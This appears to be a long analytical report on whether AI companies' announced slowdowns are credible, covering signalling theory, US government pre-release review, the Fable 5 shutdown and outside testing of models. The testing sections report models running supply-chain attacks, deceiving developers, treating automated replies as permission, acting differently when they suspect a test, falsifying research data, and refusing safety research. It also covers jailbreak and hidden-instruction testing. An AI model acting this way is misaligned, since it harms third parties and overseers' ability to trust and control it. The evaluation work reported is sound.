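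A costly signal is one that would take too much money or effort to fake. The standard example is education, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful, but able people find it much easier to get one. If the less able decide that a degree isn't worth the effort, an employer can treat one as evidence of ability. This works only if the degree is harder to get for the people it is meant to screen out.

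For a company that claims to have slowed, let *B* be the value of being believed, and let *C* be what the claim would cost a company that had not slowed at all. If *B* is greater than *C*, bluffing pays, and outsiders should expect to hear the claim from both sorts of company. The claim is good evidence only if *C* is greater than *B*. Since it costs almost nothing to publish a blog post, *C* comes down to the risk of exposure:

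*C* = *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability that somebody exposes the bluff, and *L* is what the company then loses. If being believed is worth $100 million and *L* is $1 billion, bluffing loses money on average when *p* is above 10%.

A company's statement that it has slowed can be much stronger evidence when few companies would risk saying so falsely. Suppose a company is equally likely to have slowed or not, and every company that slows says so. If half of the companies that haven't slowed would also say so, the statement should raise your estimate that the company has slowed from 50% to 67%. If only one in twenty of them would, your estimate should rise to about 95%.

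Halting training for a month sets a company's research back by a month, but a company can say it has halted training without losing anything. So that loss doesn't make the announcement credible unless outsiders have some way of seeing the pause. Telling critics that slowing down was painful explains why a real pause would be impressive, but doesn't give them a reason to think there was one.

OpenAI's account of its September pause would be fairly easy to disprove if it were false. OpenAI gave the date of the incident, said which run it had abandoned and later named the day training resumed. It also admitted that its automatic stop had failed, which it is unlikely to have invented. But its phrase "most capable models" is harder to check, because OpenAI decides which models that includes. Anthropic's claim of "several weeks" without "higher-risk" environments is even vaguer, and it is hard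 to think of a fact that would contradict it.

There is more reason to believe Anthropic's November statement. Amodei named the month in which the large pretraining run would start, and hundreds of employees must know whether such a run has begun. Many of them care about the subject. That summer, more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had also become a listed company on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared. Investors in the United States can sue a listed company over false statements that matter to its share price, so the listing had raised *L*.

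The weak part of the claim is the November date. Outsiders may eventually find out when pretraining began, but only Anthropic knows when it would have begun otherwise, and a company can claim a six-week delay by citing an optimistic schedule afterwards. The delay to Astra's release is hard to measure for the same reason.

### Why companies might say it anyway

Gizmodo took the bluntest view of the summer's announcements, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paid lip service to global guardrails while continuing their own internal development. Nolan pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers.

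The companies have publicized their pauses. OpenAI promoted its August slowdown in its policy newsletter under the heading "When progress requires pacing". It released its statement about GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects that established AI companies have a larger ambition. He argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let the established ones write the rules and keep everyone else out. Le Pogam runs a smaller AI company, so he has an interest in the matter, as does nearly everyone in this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first essay on the subject by Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that the company's warnings have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

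Semafor's less hostile explanation is that safety is part of the product, because OpenAI won't last long if what it sells is unreliable. GPT-6.1 fits this explanation well, since a customer who hires an agent to do a job has ordinary commercial reasons to dislike one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. If Semafor is right, the companies deserve less moral credit for slowing down, but their claims are easier to believe because slowing down was in their interest.

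AI companies can also use safety as an excuse, since delays are common and many have nothing to do with danger. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the release date for its planned Claude Opus 3.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* placed this in a wider run of delays, with OpenAI and Google reportedly struggling with disappointing results. A company with disappointing results now could say that it was being careful, and so could one with a good model but too few chips to serve it to everybody.

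There isn't much sign in the 2026 cases that companies used safety as a cover for other problems. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.1 had become more deceptive, which a company making excuses for a weak model would be unlikely to volunteer. Mythos Preview's partners would have noticed if it had been bad at hacking. A chip shortage is harder to rule out for Mythos Preview, because limited access would look the same from outside whatever the reason.

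A company's motives also affect how it describes the model. It may call a nearly complete model "in development" to make the delay sound like a sacrifice of capability and to discourage questions about who inside the company is already using it. Another company might say that an unfinished model is complete and too dangerous to release, to convince investors and recruits that it is ahead. Either description could be honest, because "finished" can mean many things.

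Some evidence suggests that publicity is not the whole explanation. In its August post, Anthropic did not mention seeking credit for February's rollback or April's freeze when they happened, and both were inconvenient.

 A company that slowed down only for applause would have had little reason to bother with either.

### What the companies say they paid

Amodei replies to the sceptics that time is Anthropic's scarcest resource. He argues that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. Lotz reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. At least one rival, Google, did not wait for them and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

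Amodei also claims more broadly that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes gives something up in the near term to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it seems to. The November delay looks more like a free choice, but the summer's RL pause probably belongs in the last group, because Anthropic could hardly have kept its riskiest environments running unchanged after its models had got into other people's computers.

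Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the rise may have had other causes. But if even part of it was a response to the essay, then *B* is large, and deterring a bluff would take a correspondingly large penalty.

Other critics accept that the pauses happened but think they were too small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, compared with Anthropic's six weeks,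 and probably an agreement with China.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

A company can make its later statements more believable by binding itself in advance. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger protections at each level of dangerous capability. If the protections weren't ready when a model reached the next level, the company was supposed to hold the model back or stop training. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that backed away from the commitment to pause.

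GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives competition as the company's main reason. If Anthropic stopped to build protections while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research" that mattered. The other reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

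That second reason is about signalling. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop work if it said a model was dangerous, so people had good reason to believe such a warning. They could learn much less from its silence, because the policy gave the company a reason to say nothing. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to be frank, but its warnings are weaker evidence than they used to be because it no longer has to stop work after giving one.

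The competitive argument against pausing turned out to be a poor description of what Anthropic would do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted in August that the company had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own guardrails. By then it had paused some RL anyway. In September Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. In November Anthropic put off its next model while Google was still releasing new ones. In February it had given much the same situation as a reason not to promise a pause.

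Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He would presumably say that choosing a delay is different from promising one in advance, and he would be right. Anthropic set the length of this delay itself. In January it will judge whether its own security and alignment are good enough, and it can begin pretraining as soon as it decides they are.

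## How US government review before release works

When Anthropic delays a model, it also decides whether the reason for the delay has gone away. Under government review, officials get access to the model before customers do, test it, and may ask the company to change its launch plans. That means someone outside the company knows what state the model is in. US officials have told the public very little, so outsiders have had to piece the process together from company statements, unnamed sources and a lawsuit.

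President Trump created the process with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 covers new AI models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a voluntary review.

### Section 3, step by step

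Agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the label that qualifies it for early review. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that the order doesn't otherwise define the term.

Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Presumably it also stops companies from training a model on the questions. But the public can't see any scores, and Hickok suspects that even a model's own developers may not see them without security clearance. Those scores would be very useful for judging how finished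 a model was. They might even include a comparison of Astra in early August with the version OpenAI released, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps defend American military systems, so its staff know what a dangerous hacking tool looks like, and they also have uses for one. Semafor's *View* argues that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The NSA director has to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House. The order sets no deadline for the decision and gives companies no way to appeal.

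Once a model has the label, its developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", though officials could finish much sooner. The period ends when the first selected partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The shorter period is less of a burden on companies, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a review could miss risks if it is too short. The order doesn't cover what happens if officials find something alarming during the review.

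The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let banks, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their software before criminals have the same tool. The choice also gives those partners an advantage over their competitors and gives officials a say in who a private company's first customers are. Hickok objects in particular to an intelligence agency having that say.

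Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so they kept the powers they already had under other laws and used one of those powers ten days later.

### Early checkpoint or finished model

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. But at a meeting on 4 August, White House staff reportedly encouraged AI companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Axios' *Scoop* attributes this to people familiar with the discussions, and Fortune (2026) adds that officials did not want early checkpoints. The advice needn't conflict with the order, since a company could ask about a model's status during training and share the model shortly before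 launch. But if companies leave both steps until the end, a model described as "under development" could be nearly finished.

Reviewing a model during training gives everyone more time to respond. If officials find that a half-trained model can already break into well-defended systems, the company can change the rest of the training and tighten security before its own staff start using the model widely. But the results go out of date, because the model will probably get better at hacking as training continues. The safeguards may not exist yet, in which case nobody can test them. The company also has to trust the government with its unreleased technology for longer.

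If officials wait until the model is finished, they can try to break the safeguards it will launch with, and their findings should still be true at launch. But by then the company has set a launch date and has little time to retrain anything. Its staff may also have been using the model for months, in which case the review comes too late to deal with the dangers of internal use.

A model can still be changing in its last 30 days before release, so a company can give officials a long review of the final product only by delaying the launch. Suppose Northmoor, the invented company, had given the government a full 30 days with Kestrel before releasing it on 28 May. Access would have begun on 28 April, when Kestrel was still in safety training. Northmoor froze the weights four days later, and its filter against cyberattacks was not ready until 23 May. Officials would have started by testing a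 version that customers would never use. To give them 30 days with the finished product, Northmoor would have had to delay the release until 22 June.

The August advice helps outsiders interpret a slowdown. If companies follow it, a model under government review is probably close to its final capabilities, even if the company describes it as "in development". Its weights may still change, as Kestrel's would have. Outsiders can only presume this about any particular model, because the advice isn't binding and nobody has to announce when a review began.

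### What outsiders know about the framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework on time but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about that day's meetings.

According to Axios, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Officials have not clearly defined either condition. The framework exempts open models, which anybody can download. This exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source labs, though exempt, worry that closed models will gain an advantage by being "government-approved".

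During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Axios doesn't specify whose employees these are, but they are probably the government's, because the order calls for protection against insider risks when officials have access. If the limits also applied to the company's own staff, the review would interrupt internal use, and a release hold would burden the company much more than it usually does.

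A mix of administration officials runs the review, and no single office is in charge. Outsiders don't know what the threshold for review is, what happens to a model that does badly, or whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose who took part. OpenAI could therefore choose whether to confirm that it had submitted Astra. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so developers can tell whether the review applies to them.

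Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration set up the process without any legal authority. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials because nearly everything else was redacted.

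On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But it gave the group a list of what it was withholding, which is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government presents as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a covered model.

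The government says it is withholding those messages because the names in them come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that, in the joint choice of partners, a company sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared.

The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework was complete. The latest is from 17 September, two weeks after Astra's release. Officials were therefore still clearing partners after customers could use Astra. The list doesn't identify the models, so these clearances may have been for Astra's restricted cybersecurity uses or for another model.

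The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that argument by 6 November.

### CAISI's separate agreements

The government was testing unreleased models well before Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them under agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made models available for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The earlier agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, and officials didn't have to label a model first.

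| | CAISI's agreements | Review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | major new models from companies with an agreement | closed models that officials label as covered |
| Main concern | cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats | cyberattacks and national security |
| When | before and after release | up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Who is in charge | CAISI | the NSA director for the label, various officials for the review |
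| What the public sees | some of CAISI's assessments | nothing, unless a company or an official chooses to talk |

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It requires agencies to consult the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, about section 3 as a whole. But it doesn't list that official among the people the NSA director must consult before labelling a model.

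Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. White House officials also made CAISI take down the May announcement. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order had given CAISI's job to a new group. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's role.

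CAISI kept testing in private. It seems to have resumed at least some of its public work by July. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI judged a Chinese open model that month to be about six months behind the American ones.

Both arrangements now exist, so a company that says "the government tested our model" could mean either, and the testers might have had different checkpoints, weeks apart. In his remarks about Astra, for example, Altman told Axios that it would become more important to engage closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". He may have meant CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, but he didn't name the body that had reviewed Astra.

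### GPT-5.6 on the day of its launch

In late June, while officials were still writing the framework, they restricted a model before release for the first time. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol, when two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that US intelligence agencies wanted a chance to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models.

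OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sol was almost certainly complete. That day OpenAI published a system card, test results and prices, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Sol was also below the Critical threshold, so OpenAI had no reason to wait under its own Preparedness Framework.

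Altman posted more bluntly that a limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on". So OpenAI had already approved the release when the government intervened.

The safeguards were perhaps the least settled part. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes block legitimate work and planned to adjust them using feedback from the preview. But a company can adjust any product this way, and OpenAI had been willing to launch without that feedback.

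The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days. OpenAI could hardly have done much training in that time and gave no sign of wanting to, so this is about as clear a case of a finished model being held back as outsiders are likely to see.

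### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch

In Anthropic's case, the public was already using the model. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, a few days earlier. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

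The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the US government's order to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as narrow. It said the company had seen the method expose only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without bypassing any safeguards.

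More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that the Mythos models were very good at finding flaws, but not uniquely good. He did think Mythos was especially strong at writing working attacks, so the government's concern had some basis, but that was a much better reason to restrict Mythos than to restrict Fable.

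The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. On 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, Fable returned worldwide with additional safeguards, while Mythos returned only for approved US organisations. In return, Lutnick wrote, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

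Fable was therefore a finished model, but the model, or at least the protections around it, changed during the restriction. Customers who returned on 1 July got a slightly different version from the one they had lost access to on 12 June.

Anthropic's early cooperation with the US government did not prevent the shutdown. The two had worked together for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown, also had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release.

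### What made the two cases visible

People could tell that Fable was complete because they had been using it. The evidence for GPT-5.6 was its system card, its prices, the roughly 20 organisations with access, and its launch less than two weeks later. Under those conditions, it would have been hard to pass off a model that still needed a lot of work as ready.

The companies' interests also made it easier to tell that the model was finished. Both wanted the restriction to end, so they had a strong incentive to tell people that the model was ready and the government was holding it back. A company that announces its own slowdown has no such incentive.

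Outsiders learned almost nothing from the government. The Commerce Department never published its letters to Anthropic, and National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Outsiders could easily tell what had happened in both cases because officials stepped in at or after launch. Under the framework, officials are supposed to step in earlier, when a model may have no customers, prices or system card. If they ask for two more weeks at that stage, the company can call the delay extra safety work or say nothing.

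### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Critics argue that the administration has in practice created the licensing system that section 3 disclaims. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives the fullest version of this argument. He returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner thinks several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials now decide what standards a powerful model has to meet, who can use it early, and when everyone else can use it.

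Conner emphasizes that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, two weeks before OpenAI "voluntarily" agreed to limit GPT-5.6. A company that has just seen its rival's best model taken offline has reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. Conner's think tank leans left, but free-market advocates have reached much the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

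Just Security argues that the administration would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress to set up a formal licensing system, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt without it. A request avoids this problem because a company that agrees to it has no order to challenge in court.

The administration's answer begins with section 3, which rules out reading the review as mandatory. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not because the government was becoming stricter in general. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls on Fable only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

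Trump has kept to the voluntary approach since then. On 29 September he and executives from six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. It created no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI's account gives the administration some support, since the company described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

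A licensing system normally requires companies to ask for permission and penalizes those that go ahead without it. The order does neither. Export controls can serve as something like a penalty, as they did for Anthropic, but the Fable case doesn't show that officials will punish a company for skipping the review, because Anthropic had brought the government in before launch. The official's complaint about "begging" suggests that the dispute was over what to do once the model was out. Companies may find that more worrying, since they can't avoid such a dispute by taking part in the review.

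The administration is right about the law, but the critics are mostly right about the effect on the few companies whose models are powerful enough to qualify. If a company refused a review and released a covered model on schedule, that would settle much of the argument. No such case is public, but one could have happened without the public knowing, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who takes part.

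Several of the critics object to the lack of rules for using this power, not to the government having it. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a public process that would also bind the next administration. Anthropic protested against the shutdown but, in the same statement, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Such a process could require a dated public record of which version officials examined and what they decided. Neither the GPT-5.6 restriction nor the Fable restriction produced such a record.

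## What testers do and which version they test

Outside testers often see a model before customers do, and many publish their results. Those results could show the public how finished a model was during its review, but most testers describe the version only loosely, as "near-final" or "pre-release". The company may also keep changing the model after the test, sometimes because of what the testers found.

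### One test from start to finish

Consider Kestrel again, the invented model, during its safety training in late April. Northmoor asks an outside institute to test it.

The two sides first agree on how long the test will last, which protections Northmoor will switch off, whether the testers can read the model's chain of thought, and what they may publish. The terms of real tests vary a good deal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them, according to OpenAI's system card. Four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards could see which layer of protection had blocked each request, which ordinary users can't. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI under which they provide models with few safeguards or none, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

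Northmoor then provides a checkpoint. Testers usually get access to a model running on the company's computers, not a copy of the weights, so they have to trust the company to tell them which checkpoint they are using.

The institute first tests what Kestrel can do without restrictions, so Northmoor turns off the filters and may supply a helpful-only version. Otherwise, a refusal would look like a lack of ability. On an OpenAI test of practical biology laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI's warning level for that test is 80%, so whether Astra passed it depended on how refusals were counted.

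A capable model with no safeguards is dangerous to run, so testers need a sealed environment for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The institute then tests the safeguards, with Kestrel's protections switched on. The most serious flaw it can find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in older models and several hours in newer ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. As of December 2025, they had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

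The institute also tests how Kestrel behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Testers give it an ordinary task with an opportunity to cheat or exceed its instructions, then read the transcript to see whether it took the opportunity.

The institute reports any faults to Northmoor privately, with transcripts so that engineers can reproduce them. Northmoor fixes what it can, and the institute tests again. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and searched for new ones. The old jailbreaks no longer worked well enough to concern OpenAI, but it found new ones that it then had to block.

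A retest that only repeats the old attacks may just show that the model has learned the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism, arguing that Astra improved enormously on tests aimed at known faults but only two- or threefold in realistic work. That is a little unfair to OpenAI. The two- or threefold figure fits agents that were told when to ask permission, where 3% of Astra's tasks ended badly against 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Without those instructions, the figures were 3.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI also built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have trained on them. Still, the criticism is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the tests.

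### What testers can measure early

Testers can measure capability on an early checkpoint because later training usually adds ability and seldom removes much. If Kestrel can break into a web browser in April, it can very probably do so in May. A success therefore sets a minimum for later versions, while a failure is much weaker evidence about them because the model may still learn the skill.

Testing early also gives people time to find mistakes in the tests. In one OpenAI test, a model had to pick out any of five candidate proteins that would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many would bind, but somebody had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting, and some interim checkpoints inferred from it that only one would. OpenAI is retiring the test.

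Safeguards have to wait until late in development, even when a filter already exists, because the filter may depend on the model's weights. OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. If engineers tune a classifier to a checkpoint from April, further training of the model could make the classifier less accurate. The model's refusals are also unsettled until late, because safety training is often one of the last steps.

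A model's conduct can also change late in training. Testers should look for bad habits early, since training is the best way to remove them, but a model that behaves well in April may still behave badly after another month of RL.

Many companies therefore test at both stages, so a model under review has usually acquired most of its abilities but is still changing in other ways.

### AISI's tests of Astra

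AISI based its main test of Astra's conduct on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so Astra could not reach any real system.

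AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond the challenge. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and its actions included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to a project to win trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

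The figures above come from OpenAI's system card. AISI's own report, published on 28 September, gives a higher rate. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs included a successful supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never carried one out. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when Astra launched, so the difference may come from later runs or a change in the test.

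Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

The main reason to doubt the result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out the simulation's mistakes. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly decided that part of their surroundings was simulated, and then acted against real systems.

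In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved much better than Sol, but in AISI's test it behaved worse. Both results can be right, because each organization tried a small number of situations. AISI also looked for sabotage while Astra helped with AI safety research in a simulated company, and found none. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid detection by monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

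### CAISI and the private testers

Astra's system card does not mention CAISI. CAISI's best-documented test of an OpenAI product is from July 2025 and involved ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

CAISI found two flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Early access helped CAISI prepare, but CAISI developed the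 attack after customers had the product.

Several private testers examined Astra. Irregular, a security company, set it 226 challenges on real software and hardware that contained no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

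SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's skills and safeguards. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% against Sol. The four firms looking for jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

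Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it would falsify the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human when asked follow-up questions.

These tests give outsiders a lot of information about Astra but not much about which Astra it was:

| Test | Version described | Stated difference from the released model |
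|---|---|---|
| AISI, Astra's conduct | from before release | cyber classifiers off |
| Apollo, Astra's conduct | "near-final, representative" | none |
| SecureBio, Astra's biology skills and safeguards | a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one, and two set-ups with safeguards | classifiers off for the skills tests, and no refusals in the helpful-only version |
| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | a checkpoint with safeguards on | none |
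| Irregular, Astra's hacking skills | not identified | none |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | an early version, then the released product | none for the version it attacked |

None of the Astra entries includes a date for the checkpoint. Even a rough date would help settle how finished Astra was when OpenAI announced its slowdown. For instance, if Irregular got its 86 successes in the first week of August, that would be strong evidence that Astra's hacking skills were already near their final level, whereas a result from late August would not help answer the question.

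Testers can easily make clear which version they tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether models sabotage safety research, calls one of its four models "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and explains that it was a snapshot from before release. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but the preview often refused to help with safety research. The name helps readers avoid assuming that the released Opus 4.5 does the same, since later training could easily change such a habit.

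### When the company changes the model after the test

Suppose again that a tester finds a trick that gets past Kestrel's filter every time. Northmoor had frozen checkpoint A on 2 May, and after more safety training it releases checkpoint B instead. How much of the report on A still applies depends on the finding and on how Northmoor fixed the fault:

| Finding about checkpoint A | If Northmoor had changed only the filter | After more safety training |
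|---|---|---|
| It can carry out a certain attack when safeguards are off | still applies | very probably applies, and a short check is enough |
| It can't carry out that attack | still applies | probably applies, unless the training also added skills |
| Its safeguards stop a certain jailbreak | test again | test again |
| It keeps to its instructions | still applies to the model itself | test again |

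The retest has to cover more than the original fault. Training Kestrel to resist one trick could make it refuse legitimate work, or leave it open to a different trick. The institute therefore has to repeat most of its tests of safeguards and conduct on B, but can keep most of its work on capability.

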